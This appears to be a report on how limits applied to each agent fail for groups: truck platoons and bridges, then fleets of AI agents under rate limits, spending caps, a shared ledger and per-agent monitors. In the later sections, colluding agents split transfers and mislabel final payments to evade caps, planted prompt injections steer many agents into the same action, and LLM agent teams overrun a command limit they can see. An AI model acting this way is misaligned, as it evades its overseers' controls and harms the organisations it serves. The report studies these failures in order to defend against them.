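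These bounds stop disturbances from growing, but they don't guarantee a safe emergency stop. In the simulations, the leader never braked harder than 0.5 metres per second squared, about a twelfth of full braking in the stopping example. The model also puts no limit on how hard a vehicle can brake, so it can't represent trucks with mismatched brakes. Suppose the follower in the table's last row starts to slow half a second after the truck ahead, the longest delay the bound allows for. If the follower can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the truck ahead at 6, the follower needs a gap of 23 metres to stop safely but has only 13. A platoon's gap has to satisfy both the stopping condition and the stability bound, so it has to be the larger of the two gaps they require.

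### Platoons on public roads

In a German trial, professional drivers drove two linked trucks on the A9 motorway between Nuremberg and Munich over seven months. The logistics company DB Schenker, the truck maker MAN and Fresenius University of Applied Sciences ran the trial with government funding. *Truck Platooning Pilot in Germany Deemed Runaway Success* (Cullen, 2019) reports the partners' results. The trucks covered about 35,000 kilometres at gaps of 15 to 21 metres. The system worked smoothly 98% of the time, and drivers had to intervene about once every 2,000 kilometres. Fuel consumption fell by 3% to 4%.

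At 80 kilometres an hour, the usual limit for heavy trucks on German motorways, a gap of 15 metres is about 0.7 seconds. With a delay of a tenth of a second and a leader that can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping condition holds as long as the follower can brake at about 4.6 or more. At 10 metres, the follower would need about 5. By the end of the trial, the drivers said they would prefer a gap of 10 to 15 metres because the system responded so fast. But the link had already dealt with response time, and drivers can't feel a mismatch in brakes until both trucks have to stop as hard as they can.

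The partners called the system safe, but the trial covered too little distance to show that. Even 35,000 kilometres without a crash would only make it unlikely that the true rate was worse than about one crash in 12,000 kilometres, and ordinary trucks crash far less often than that. The trial is better evidence that a haulage company can use platoons in its daily routine, at gaps shorter than an American 300-foot rule would allow.

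A trial of partially automated trucks began in April 2025 on Interstate 70 between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis, Indiana. According to the Ohio Department of Transportation's *Ohio and Indiana Deploy Partially Automated Trucks on Interstate 70*, the second truck steers, accelerates and brakes automatically on parts of the route, following the path of the first. Each truck has a driver with 260 hours of training. A purple light on the cab shows police when the trucks are platooning. The department described the gap only as closer than is typical.

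One aim of the trial was to test the technology in Midwestern weather, since most trials of automated vehicles had taken place in warmer states. Pennsylvania's rules would not allow platooning in some of that weather. By July 2025, the two trucks had driven more than 2,700 miles and nearly 50 hours in platooning mode, according to DriveOhio (2025), Ohio's office for new transport technology. The second truck had used less fuel with the system on. The trial was due to continue until April 2026.

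Kratos, the defence company that supplied the system, has since sent two of its own trucks from North Carolina to southern California. CDLLife's *Platooning autonomous trucks haul ‘critical race equipment’ for NASCAR on 2,500-mile trek* gives the company's account of the journey, which began on June 13, 2026. Kratos called the deployment "unmanned", although a safety operator rode in the second truck.

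Fully driverless trucks may weaken the case for platoons, because a truck that drives itself doesn't need a human leader. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reports that EASE Logistics, the haulier in the Ohio trial, now also has two electric trucks with no cab carrying goods between its sites in Marysville. Driverless trucks could still save fuel by driving close together, and they would then need the same link and allowance for brakes.

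### When a car cuts in or the link fails

The short gap is safe only while the vehicle directly ahead is part of the platoon. If a car moves into the middle of a 21-metre gap, the truck behind it is about 8 metres from a vehicle that sends it no messages and can probably brake much harder than a truck. Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the truck at 5, and the truck's sensors and brakes take half a second to respond. At 25 metres per second, the stopping condition then requires a gap of 36 metres. If the truck slows by 2 metres per second, it needs about 14 seconds to open up the missing 28 metres. Until then, it can't be sure of stopping in time if the car brakes hard.

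The second truck in the Ohio trial slows or stops automatically if something moves between it and the first truck. Pennsylvania requires a platoon to disengage when another vehicle needs the space to overtake, cut in, or enter or leave the road. The German researchers found that drivers considered cut-ins unpleasant but not critical. This is reassuring for ordinary traffic, where a car that cuts in seldom brakes hard right afterwards.

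If the radio link fails, the follower still has its own sensors, but it slows later. With a delay of half a second and the original pair of brakes, the safe gap rises from 13 metres to 23. A truck that was 13 metres behind its leader needs five seconds to fall back to 23 if it drives 2 metres per second slower than the leader. The driver can't be relied on to brake in time during those seconds, because 13 metres at this speed is about half a second of travel, less than most people need to react. To stay safe even when the link fails, an operator has to keep the gap at 23 metres all the time. That is still less than half of what a human driver needs, though it saves less fuel than a 13-metre gap.

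The same failure can make the line unstable. Without the reported accelerations, the minimum headway for stability rises from 0.67 to 1.0 seconds in the example with one vehicle ahead, and from 0.31 to 1.0 seconds in the example with three. Ma and colleagues left the problem of lost messages to future work.

Messages can also arrive late, and the delay varies. Engineers have usually designed for the longest delay they expect, which wastes road space if long delays are rare. Aguilera, Jaque and colleagues (2026), in *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays*, account for how often each length of delay occurs. In their example, with a headway of 0.6 seconds and messages at most 200 milliseconds apart, the longest constant delay allowed is just under 40 milliseconds. Their method allows some longer delays if most are short enough to compensate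 and all are under 200 milliseconds, so that messages arrive in order.

The guarantee holds on average, so a disturbance could still grow in an unlucky run of late messages. It also depends on Aguilera and colleagues' assumption that each message's delay is independent of earlier delays on the same link and of delays on the platoon's other links. Radio interference or jamming could break this assumption by slowing every link at once for several messages in a row.

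## What closely spaced trucks do to bridges and to passing drivers

The stopping condition and the stability bound concern only the trucks in the platoon. A platoon that satisfies both can still put more weight on a bridge than its designers allowed for, or leave drivers behind it no safe way to pass. The long gaps required between ordinary trucks prevent much of this, whether or not lawmakers intended them to.

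### Several legal trucks on one span

American law limits the weight of each truck, usually to 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) on interstate highways. It also limits the weight on any group of a truck's axles according to their spacing, so a heavy truck has to spread its weight along the road. Both limits are per-agent rules, which apply to each truck separately, however close the next one is.

Close spacing hardly matters on a short span, because only one truck fits. On a long span, several trucks can add to the load at once. If the span rests on a support at each end, a weight bends the middle in proportion to its distance from the nearer end, so it has the most effect at the middle itself. Suppose three 80,000-pound trucks cross a 300-foot span. Each measures 54 feet from first axle to last, and they are 30 feet apart, so their centres are 84 feet apart. When the second truck is in the middle,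 the other two are each 66 feet from an end and each have 66/150, or 44%, of its effect. Together the three bend the middle of the span as much as a single weight of about 150,000 pounds there.

Engineers designed most American bridges built before the 2000s to an older standard. Its design load for long spans is 640 pounds per foot of lane plus a single 18,000-pound weight. An evenly spread load bends a span half as much as the same weight placed in the middle, so on a 300-foot span the design load is equivalent to 114,000 pounds in the middle. One 80,000-pound truck is well within that, but three trucks 30 feet apart exceed it by about a third. If they are 70 feet apart, each of the outer two has the effect of only 17% of its weight in the middle, and the total is about 108,000 pounds, just within the design load.

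The current standard combines the same 640 pounds per foot with a whole truck of 72,000 pounds, which makes about 168,000 pounds and covers all three trucks even at 30 feet. (These sums treat each truck as a single point, which slightly exaggerates its effect.)

### How many bridges fall short

Engineers express a bridge's capacity for a particular load as a rating factor. They take the bridge's strength, subtract what it needs to hold up its own weight, and divide the remainder by the effect of the load, with safety margins on each quantity. A factor below 1.0 means the bridge lacks the capacity for that load. The margins are wider for a new design than for the "operating" rating, which sets the most an existing bridge may carry.

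The Federal Highway Administration's *Truck Platooning Impacts on Bridges* (2021) gives operating ratings for the 163,292 bridges on the main American highway networks. The study covered three types of truck, including a typical five-axle truck weighing 40 US tons, in platoons of two, three and four. It measured spacing from the rear axle of one truck to the front axle of the next. The engineers adjusted each bridge's recorded rating for the design load by how much more, or less, the platoon would strain a span of that length, rather than modeling every bridge. A bridge rated 1.2 for the design load would be rated about 0.9 for a platoon that strained it a third more than the design load does.

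The table gives the number of bridges that fall below 1.0 under the most demanding of the three truck types.

| Trucks in platoon | 30 feet apart | 50 feet apart | 70 feet apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,468 | 497 | 70 |
| 3 | 2,309 | 652 | 85 |
| 4 | 2,583 | 665 | 89 |

None of these bridges falls below 1.0 under a single truck, but the counts leave out bridges already below 1.0 for the design load. Lubin Gao of the Federal Highway Administration writes in ASPIRE (2022), a magazine about concrete bridges, that 98.4% of the bridges can carry every platoon tested, but that percentage counts the omitted bridges as adequate. With those bridges included, 1,949 fall short under a single truck and 5,075 under four trucks 30 feet apart, and about 97% can carry every platoon.

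Spacing matters more than the number of trucks. Spacing four trucks 50 feet apart instead of 30 spares about three-quarters of the bridges in the table's bottom row, while cutting the platoon to two trucks and keeping them 30 feet apart spares 43%. An operator could protect most of the weaker bridges by widening the gaps before the platoon reaches them. The Federal Highway Administration expects that only a small number of bridges would need strengthening to carry two-truck platoons with the trucks about 40 feet apart.

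These figures may be too optimistic for minor roads. When the engineers analysed 2,941 lines of girders from a broader sample of bridges, a larger share fell short. They attributed this to the older and weaker bridges on smaller highways.

A bridge strong enough to carry a platoon can still wear out sooner if trucks cross it in platoons. Repeated loading can crack steel at stresses far below those that would break it at once, and engineers usually assume that the damage from each crossing grows with the cube of the swing in stress. In the 300-foot example, the platoon causes 1.88 times the stress swing of a single truck, and so 6.6 times the damage. Three trucks crossing separately would do three times the damage of one, so the platoon wears out the steel more than twice as fast for the same freight.

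In *Truck Platooning Impacts on Bridges*, the second phase of the federal study, Kozy, Bonachera Martin and colleagues (2025) identify fatigue in medium and long steel spans as the most likely problem. They rated more than 2,000 real bridges and simulated future traffic by grouping heavy trucks from roadside weight records into platoons. They found no need to change the operating-level strength rating based on the current design load, because the evenly spread part of that load already covers the additional strain.

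### Trucks that report their weight

Researchers in Nebraska concluded instead that platoons could safely carry more than the legal weight. Bridge rules include wide margins partly because engineers don't know how much the trucks on a bridge will weigh. If a platoon reduces that uncertainty, bridges can carry heavier loads at the same level of safety.

Engineers measure this level of safety with the reliability index, β. It is the average margin between a bridge's strength and its load, divided by the standard deviation of that margin:

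β = (average strength − average load) / √(σ²_strength + σ²_load)

Jay Puckett and Joshua Steelman of the University of Nebraska work through an example in ASPIRE (2024). The bending strength of a small concrete bridge averages 1,715 units, with a standard deviation of 137. The load, including the bridge's own weight, averages 979, with a standard deviation of 136. The reliability index is the difference between the two averages (736) divided by the standard deviation of that difference (193), or 3.8. If strength and load follow bell curves, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is less than one in ten thousand. New designs aim for an index of 3.5, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 4,300, and operating ratings aim for 2.5, or about one in 160.

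In the ordinary case, Puckett and Steelman assume the traffic load averages 20% above its nominal value, with a standard deviation of 20% of that average. For trucks that measure and report their axle weights and spacing, they consider it realistic to assume an average 10% above nominal, with a standard deviation of between zero and 10%. The index then rises to between 5.2 and 5.6. The traffic load could increase by 30% to 45% before the index fell to 3.5.

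The bridges in these calculations span only 35 to 50 feet, too short to hold two whole trucks in one lane. The example supports the argument about uncertainty but doesn't test what happens when trucks crowd onto a long span. The Nebraska Department of Transportation's *Truck Platooning Effects on Girder Bridges* (2020) summarises a study that tested this. The researchers varied the length and number of spans, the number of trucks and the traffic in the next lane, and found that loads well above the legal limit could still meet the target of 2.5.

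A second summary, the Nebraska Department of Transportation's *Truck Platooning Effects on Girder Bridges* (2023), reports that this holds even when the trucks are close together. It also covers serviceability, which includes cracking in concrete girders. Bridge standards set no reliability target for serviceability, so the researchers derived one from existing design loads. The department has not put the results into practice but says it could if companies ask to run platoons.

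The federal and Nebraska results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the trucks. The federal ratings do not account for better information about a platoon's weight, while the Nebraska studies assume that every truck weighs itself and reports the result. Close coordination makes the load on a long span heavier, but it can also make that load more predictable.

The case for heavier trucks depends on accurate weight reports. Independent weighing errors partly cancel out across a platoon, but if all the trucks' sensors share a fault that makes them read 10% low, the platoon is 11% heavier than reported. The Nebraska Department of Transportation therefore makes heavier loads conditional on both data from trucking companies and effective automated enforcement.

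### Getting past a platoon

On a motorway, a driver can use the next lane to pass a platoon, but on a two-lane road the driver has to use the oncoming lane. The gaps between linked trucks are too short to pull into safely, so the driver has to pass the whole platoon at once.

*Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning with Existing Infrastructure* (Song, Freyre and Soe, 2026) calculates how long a car takes to pass a platoon. In its example, 21-metre trucks travel at 45 miles an hour with 20-metre gaps, and the car passes them at 55. Each additional truck adds 41 metres to the platoon, which takes the car about eight more seconds to pass because it gains only about 5 metres a second. Passing one truck takes 36 seconds, and passing eight takes 94. Because an oncoming car would also be approaching during that time, the driver needs 1.9 kilometres of clear road to pass one truck and 4.6 kilometres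 to pass eight.

These figures assume a cautious driver, who pulls out 66 metres behind the platoon and returns 66 metres in front of it. A driver who passed at 65 miles an hour would need about half as long for each additional truck. Song and colleagues did not test the complete model on real drivers, but a longer platoon must take longer to pass at any given speed.

They then designed an algorithm that sets limits for platoons according to the road and the traffic. It compares the length of clear road each driver needs to pass with the length that curves, hills and oncoming vehicles leave. It then reduces the platoon's speed, gaps or number of trucks until a chosen share of drivers can either pass safely or decide to stay behind. With a target of 75% on a straight, flat road, it allows four trucks if ten vehicles an hour come the other way, and two trucks if fifty do. In heavier traffic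 even two trucks are too many, and the algorithm recommends banning overtaking.

Fifty vehicles an hour is less than one a minute, so few main roads would qualify. With thirty oncoming vehicles an hour, the algorithm also misses its target on any curve with a radius below 200 kilometres, and a curve of that radius would look straight to a driver. The sight-distance model is probably too strict for practical use.

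Song and colleagues simulated a milder rule on 25 miles of US Highway 287 in Wyoming, about half of it two-lane. In one version, platoons could have at most two trucks on nearly all the two-lane sections, and overtaking was banned on a few sections. In the other, platoons could have eight trucks on the whole route. The limit reduced the average delay on the two-lane sections from 272 seconds to 255. According to the study's summary, it saved up to 150 seconds, but that is roughly the difference in delay between the two-lane and multilane sections.

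The effect on safety is less clear. Song and colleagues counted conflicts, where two vehicles would collide unless one took evasive action. They conclude that the two-truck limit caused more conflicts, because drivers brake and change lanes around the ends of each platoon and shorter platoons have more ends. But their published counts are lower with the limit in nine of the ten traffic conditions they simulated. In the busiest condition, there were 18,392 conflicts with the limit and 19,675 without it. One of the nine exactly repeats the figures for another condition and may be a copying error, which would leave eight. No platoons operate in Wyoming, so the researchers could not compare the simulation with real ones.

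A platoon could also let a passing car in partway along. Song and colleagues designed a controller that predicts the car's path, chooses a gap between two trucks, and widens it in time for the car to pull in. The driver can pass the rest of the platoon later. In their simulated example, the gap takes 31 seconds to open, which is too slow for a driver who suddenly needs to avoid an oncoming car. The platoon therefore has to start early, and the driver has to know which gap to use. The design assumes that the trucks can detect the car and that its driver follows the instructions they display or send.

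### What an exemption removes

In the earlier stopping example, a human driver needed 48 metres (157 feet), more than twice the widest spacing in the federal bridge study. Where the law requires trucks to stay 300 feet apart, two trucks in the same lane can't legally be on a 300-foot span at once. The longer distance also lets a car pass one truck at a time. The rule never guaranteed either benefit, because ordinary trucks sometimes bunch up, for example when a closed road reopens. But it usually spread the load and left room for other drivers, even where its purpose was to prevent rear-end crashes.

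An exemption for platoons removes these side effects along with the gap, so a state that wants to keep them has to write separate rules. Pennsylvania's limits on platoon length and on spacing over bridges preserve some of them. The Oregon Department of Transportation has proposed developing charts that relate a platoon's make-up and spacing to the forces on bridge spans of different lengths. Engineers could use the charts to identify bridges on freight routes where a platoon would need wider gaps.

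## Rate limits and spending caps on fleets of AI agents

A rate limit or spending cap on each agent does not by itself limit the fleet's total activity or spending. If each of N agents may take r actions a minute, together they may take N·r, and a per-agent limit fixes only r. N can grow quickly because a program can start another agent in seconds. The fleet's total limit therefore depends on who decides how many agents or accounts may exist.

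### Who controls the number

Suppose a server can handle 5,000 requests a minute, and its operator allows each agent 60. Fifty agents can send at most 3,000, which is safe. If each agent then starts a helper, the 100 agents can send up to 6,000, and the server can fail without any agent exceeding its allowance. This can happen even if no agent is trying to evade the rule, since dividing a job among helpers is a normal way to speed it up.

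Companies that sell access to AI models avoid this by limiting the customer. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sets rate limits for whole organisations, and also for projects within them, but not for individual users. A customer that starts a thousand more agents gets no extra capacity. The spending caps that customers can set for themselves may be narrower. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap can cover only one service in one project. A company with twenty projects capped at $1,000 each in effect has a limit of $20,000, and every new project raises it. Stephen and Babar (2026) explain in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that Google also enforces its own monthly maximum across the whole billing account.

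A limit on each customer does not restrict how many accounts one customer can have. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 for customers in its Start tier and $200,000 in its Scale tier, so 400 Start accounts could together spend as much as one Scale account. The company may give new customers even lower limits than Start until they have a history, partly to prevent fraud. This keeps r small for the accounts that are easiest to multiply.

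A shared limit can also cause agents to act at the same time. If a server refuses requests from fifty agents in the same second and gives each a ten-second wait, all fifty retry together and many fail again. OpenAI advises clients to add a small random delay to the stated wait to spread out retries. Refused requests count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit, so a fleet that keeps retrying can use up its allowance on failures.

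OpenAI also restricts how fast a customer's traffic grows. Its rule of thumb is that a customer already sending a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) a minute should add no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A fleet that suddenly needs ten times its usual traffic would take six such steps, or about an hour and a half, whether the burst is harmful or harmless.

### One actor with many identities

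A limit on each account works only if the provider can tell whether two accounts belong to different people. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard this is without a trusted authority to verify identities. The paper is about networks of computers that store copies of one another's files. A user who stores copies on three computers in case one is hostile gets no protection if all three are the same computer under different names.

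The computers in Douceur's model know each other only through messages. One computer can convince another that it has two separate peers only by having them do something that a single peer could not, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with g times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass for g participants, because any test that the weakest can pass, the attacker can pass g times over.
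- If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, one attacker can take them one after another and collect as many identities as it likes.
- Suppose the network accepts any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. A group of q attackers can then vouch for any number of false identities. A smaller group can too, if it has the resources to pass enough tests.
- If the honest members do not test newcomers at the same time as each other, even the weakest attacker can obtain one identity for every q honest members. With 1,000 honest members and 50 vouchers required, that makes 20 identities.

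These multiples weaken any safeguard that relies on counting participants. If each attacker can pass for 20 participants, a network designed to tolerate a third of its identities being hostile can tolerate only one hostile participant in sixty.

Resource tests work poorly for AI agents. Each test must be easy enough for a hobbyist's single agent to pass, so a company that can run a thousand agents can also pass a thousand tests. The alternative is an authority that issues identities. It may be explicit, such as a certification company, or implicit, such as the bodies that allocate internet addresses. Douceur warned that a system relying on an implicit authority can lose its protection through an unrelated change. For example, one storage network distinguished its computers partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have undone much of that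 protection.

For model providers, payment details and company checks serve as the authority. They make each extra account harder to obtain, but a determined customer can still get many. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and a 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies copying the abilities of American models on a large scale by spreading requests over many accounts and access routes. The law partly determines when a provider may treat several accounts as one.

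### A budget that no agent owns

A company can overspend even if it knows exactly how many agents it has and all of them are honest. *Global Coherence* states as a proposition that agents that each check only their own spending can't protect a budget they share. The earlier example, in which two agents each validly spend 6 from a shared budget of 10, comes from the same paper. If fifty agents shared that budget, each could validly spend the full 10 and the total could reach 500, which is N·r with the whole budget as r.

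Each agent has to check the shared total and make its payment in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. If these are separate steps, both agents can read a total of zero before either has paid, and each then spends 6.

The two remedies in *Global Coherence* are a common ledger, which checks the total before each payment, and fixed quotas that add up to the budget. Quotas need no communication when an agent spends, so they still work if the agents lose contact. They are less flexible, though, because one agent can't use another's unspent share. Each quota also has to cover its own agent's busiest hour, while a common pool only has to cover the group's busiest hour. If the agents are independent, the variance formula implies that the group's peak is much smaller relative to average spending.

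*Global Coherence* also tests the remedies on teams of three language-model agents: a planner, an executor that runs commands and a verifier. In one task, each team may run at most 20 commands in total. With no enforcement, all five teams exceeded the limit, running 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded it. A ledger that refused the twenty-first command stopped all five teams at 20. Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier also kept every team within the limit.

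Five runs for each arrangement are few, but the difference between showing teams a limit and enforcing it was large. The proposition doesn't explain why the teams with the live count exceeded the limit, because they had the information they needed and kept running commands after the count had passed 20.

The quotas did not hinder the teams, which completed more of the task than the teams with the ledger. But the ledger teams also had to pass a stricter final check, which may explain some of the difference. Quotas suit a case like this, where the designer can predict roughly what each role needs.

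An earlier round of the experiment failed because the guard counted entries in a record inside the task, while the grader counted the commands that the team ran. The guard made no difference, and teams ran between 22 and 67 commands although the limit was 20.

Some limits combine a shared pool with a ceiling on how much each part of an organisation can use. In an example from Anthropic, an organisation may send 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces always have at least 10,000 available, and can also use any of the 30,000 that the first one doesn't.

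### Fifty purchasing agents

The company with the purchasing fleet described at the start of this report comes from a simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler. Each of its fifty agents manages one product line, has its own rate limit, and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day. An order puts at risk only the part of its value that the company can't recover, for example by cancelling. The company recovers 75% on average, so a typical order of about $15,000 puts about $3,750 at risk.

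The simulated day has 1,000 short steps, or ticks. An agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in each tick. A price alert raises that chance to 5% for every agent for 50 ticks. These figures imply 125 proposed orders during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day.

With only the per-agent limits in place, the fleet exceeded the company's $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs, although no single order broke a rule. Exposure averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then changed the size of the fleet but kept the tolerance the same. The table shows exposure as a multiple of that tolerance.

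| Agents | Exposure with per-agent limits | Exposure with a shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within tolerance | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

The middle column grows in proportion to the fleet. Each agent adds $12,000, or about 4.8% of the tolerance, so the average exposure passes the tolerance at about 21 agents. The ratio reaches 48 because the fleet becomes twenty times larger while the company's tolerance stays the same. If the tolerance had grown with the fleet, the ratio would have stayed at about 2.4.

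The overspending also depends on how strongly the agents react to the alert. If it had made them ten times as likely to order instead of a hundred times, they would have proposed about 12 orders during it. By the same arithmetic, the fleet's average exposure would have been roughly 0.6 of the tolerance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose these parameters rather than measuring them in a real company, so the simulation can't show how often fleets overspend or by how much. It shows that a fleet can overspend every day while every order stays within its limits. It also allows a fair comparison of safeguards because each faces the same demand.

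### Price, reserve, confirm

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared ledger that works in three stages. It runs outside the agents, so a faulty or hijacked agent can't alter it.

First, the system sets a charge for the order, based on a pessimistic estimate of what the company would lose if the order went ahead. Only one order in twenty would lose more than this estimate. In the simulation, the charge is 52% of the order's value, or $7,800 for a $15,000 order. The system identifies the type of transaction from the tool the agent uses and the request it makes, rather than letting the agent declare it. An unrecognised transaction gets the highest charge that could apply.

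Second, the system tries to reserve the charge. Three budgets can apply to an order: the agent's, the workflow's, and the company's. If the new charge, added to what is already reserved or spent, would exceed any of these budgets, the system refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves the amount in all three at once. Because the check and the reservation happen in a single step, the two agents that each request 6 out of 10 can't both succeed. The first reserves 6, and the system refuses the second because only 4 is left.

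Third, the system confirms the charge once the order goes through, or cancels the reservation if it doesn't. A later refund can also free part of the budget.

With the ledger, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance, which puts the true rate below about 1.3% with 95% confidence. Average exposure was 0.48 of the tolerance at every fleet size. The ledger is full when charges reach $250,000, but it charges 52% of each order's value and the company loses only 25% on average, a ratio of 0.48.

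A full ledger has room for 32 orders of $15,000. Equal quotas at the same prices would be much more restrictive, because each of the fifty agents would have only $5,000 of charges to spend. That is enough for a single order of about $9,600, so the company would refuse more than half of all orders even on a quiet day.

The ledger also limits what an attacker gains by splitting a transaction. In one test, colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the per-agent caps. With those caps alone, the whole transfer went through and exposure reached 3.9 times the tolerance. With the ledger, $459,000 went through, because splitting a transfer into smaller orders doesn't reduce the total charge. When no agent could use more than 5% of the budget, the attackers moved $200,000.

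The accounting is fast. In a separate test, reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second, but the test used a single machine that kept the ledger in memory and would have lost it in a crash. A company whose agents run in several data centres has to synchronise their ledgers before making a payment that might exceed the budget. If the connection between the data centres fails, the company has to either stop such payments or risk spending the same money twice.

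### Stopping after the loss

A simpler group-level rule is a circuit breaker that lets agents spend freely until observed losses reach the tolerance, then halts the fleet. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that with instant observation, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, because the breaker stops the fleet only after the order that pushes the total past it. With a lag of 50 ticks, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance. The lag was as long as the burst of buying, so the breaker prevented very little of it.

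A company can't have an instant breaker, because nobody can tell right away what an order will cost after cancellations and refunds. The ledger avoids the wait by charging an estimate in advance. An instant breaker set slightly below the tolerance would let the fleet use nearly all of that tolerance, about twice as much as the ledger allows.

Google's spending caps for projects that use its Gemini models have a delay of about ten minutes, according to Stephen and Babar, and the customer has to pay for anything spent in that time. The possible overspend is the number of agents multiplied by what each spends per minute and by the delay in minutes. At $2 a minute each, fifty agents can overspend by $1,000 in ten minutes, and a thousand agents by $20,000. Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the true limit, but that margin may be too small for a large fleet whose agents react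 together.

The cap also lets requests already under way finish, and some caps handle recovery from a halt less well than a market would. For example, a customer who lifts a Google Cloud cap to restore service has no cap for the rest of the month unless they raise the amount. Halts in securities markets have been tested for much longer, and the exchanges have revised their rules after failures.

### What the ledger costs

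The ledger can refuse useful orders. In the Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulation, a budget equal to the tolerance let through all the routine orders placed before the alert, but only 14% of the orders that the alert prompted. Buying early made sense for each agent, so many of the refused orders would have been good ones. The basic ledger also handles orders first come, first served, so an order's chance of success depends on its timing and not on how useful it is.

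Once the burst has used up the budget, ordinary work has to wait until the next period. An agent that needs to reorder routine supplies in the afternoon can find no budget left because other agents spent it reacting to a price alert that morning. An attacker could cause this deliberately by filling the ledger with reservations.

A larger budget eases the problem but carries some risk of overspending. The ledger's charges are pessimistic, so the company can set the budget somewhat above its tolerance and still stay within it in practice. Overspending becomes more common when the budget is above about one and a half times the tolerance, and at twice the tolerance it occurred in up to 33% of runs.

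Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found two better ways to recover useful work. One was to give each workflow a smaller budget within the company's. Capping each workflow at 60% of the total raised the share of work an innocent workflow could complete from 48% to 89% when a rogue workflow tried to use the whole budget. The other was to let an approver with limited capacity authorise up to 50 further transactions in each period. This brought the work completed after the burst back to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure. A full ledger averages about $120,000, so total exposure would still be below the company's tolerance on average.

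The results may overstate the cost, because simulated orders never produce refunds that free up the budget. They may also overstate the safety, because the ledger started with correct prices.

### When the prices are wrong

The ledger guarantees that charges stay within the budget, but whether losses do depends on the prices. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that charging half the correct amount led to overspending in 32% of runs, with no sign of a problem in the ledger. When they charged four times the correct amount, agents could carry out only 5% of the business they proposed, but a manager would notice that within a day. A company that is unsure of its prices therefore has reason to start high.

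In a mixture of refundable and final payments, a ledger that charged the two types differently allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike. But attackers can exploit the distinction. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and the fleet overspent in 77% of runs.

The most serious failure can happen without an attacker, because the same event that makes agents buy together can also make their purchases harder to undo. Suppose the price spike turns out to be a false alarm and fifty agents try to cancel with the same supplier on the same afternoon. The supplier might accept one cancellation but can't absorb fifty. In the simulation, the alert reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25% of an order's value. The company therefore lost an average of 75%, but the ledger charged only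 52%, so when such orders filled the ledger, the average loss was about $360,000. The fleet exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed it within budget.

A shared total handles agents that order together, but the charges in this ledger were based on ordinary days, when recoveries do not fall together. They were too high for an ordinary day, so exposure averaged less than half the tolerance, and too low for a day when recoveries did fall together. Raising charges for the whole fleet once the alert begins would solve the problem if the system detected the alert immediately. With a delay of five ticks in a 50-tick burst, the fleet still overspent in 39% of runs. With a delay of ten ticks, the higher charges made no difference because the first orders had already filled the ledger at the old rate.

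Mohammadi and Bindschaedler leave this problem open. They suggest, as one option, that a company declare in advance which workflows might respond to the same event and charge each further order in that group more than the last. The company would not need to detect the event in time, but someone would have to foresee which agents it could affect.

### Do real agents react alike?

The simulation assumes that a shared event makes agents act together. To check this against real behaviour, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public collections of tests for language-model agents. Actions that affect the outside world, such as paying, refunding, deleting or sending, made up 22% of the agents' tool calls. A single agent typically took few of these actions, mostly towards the end of its run, so its record alone would show no burst.

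The first collection, τ-bench, gives agents customer-service tasks and runs each task repeatedly. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler treated the runs of each task as a fleet of agents facing the same situation, producing 165 fleets of at least three. They then shuffled the records to break the link between tasks and actions while keeping each type of action as common as before. Actions within a fleet agreed far more in the real records than in the shuffled ones, by 198 standard deviations in the most extreme comparison. An agent's actions depended mainly on the task rather than on which agent had it.

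This result is less surprising than the number makes it seem, because most competent agents given the same refund request should issue the refund. It confirms that agents respond alike to the same situation, but it doesn't measure how often agents in a working fleet face the same situation at the same time.

The second collection, AgentDojo, comes closer to that question. It tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agents had different tasks and shared only the planted instruction. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 35 such instructions, each encountered in at least 20 runs. On average, agents took the same external action in 84% of the runs with a given instruction. The lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

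These were also separate runs that the researchers grouped afterwards, and the instructions were written to make agents act. The runs show that a single document can trigger many agents doing unrelated work. An attacker who can plant such a document does not need to open thousands of accounts, because the victim's fleet already contains agents that are each entitled to use their own allowance.

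## Monitors that watch one agent at a time

Rate limits and spending caps limit how much agents do and spend, whatever the purpose. A monitor checks the content of the work, so it could detect a nonsensical order or an instruction that came from a planted document. But monitors usually check one agent's record at a time, and some kinds of harm don't show up in any single record.

### What a monitor can see

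A per-agent monitor is often another language model. It reads the agent's instructions, messages, and commands, along with the results of each command. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The monitor then scores how suspicious the record looks. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the action or alerts a person. A lower threshold catches more harm but produces more false alarms.

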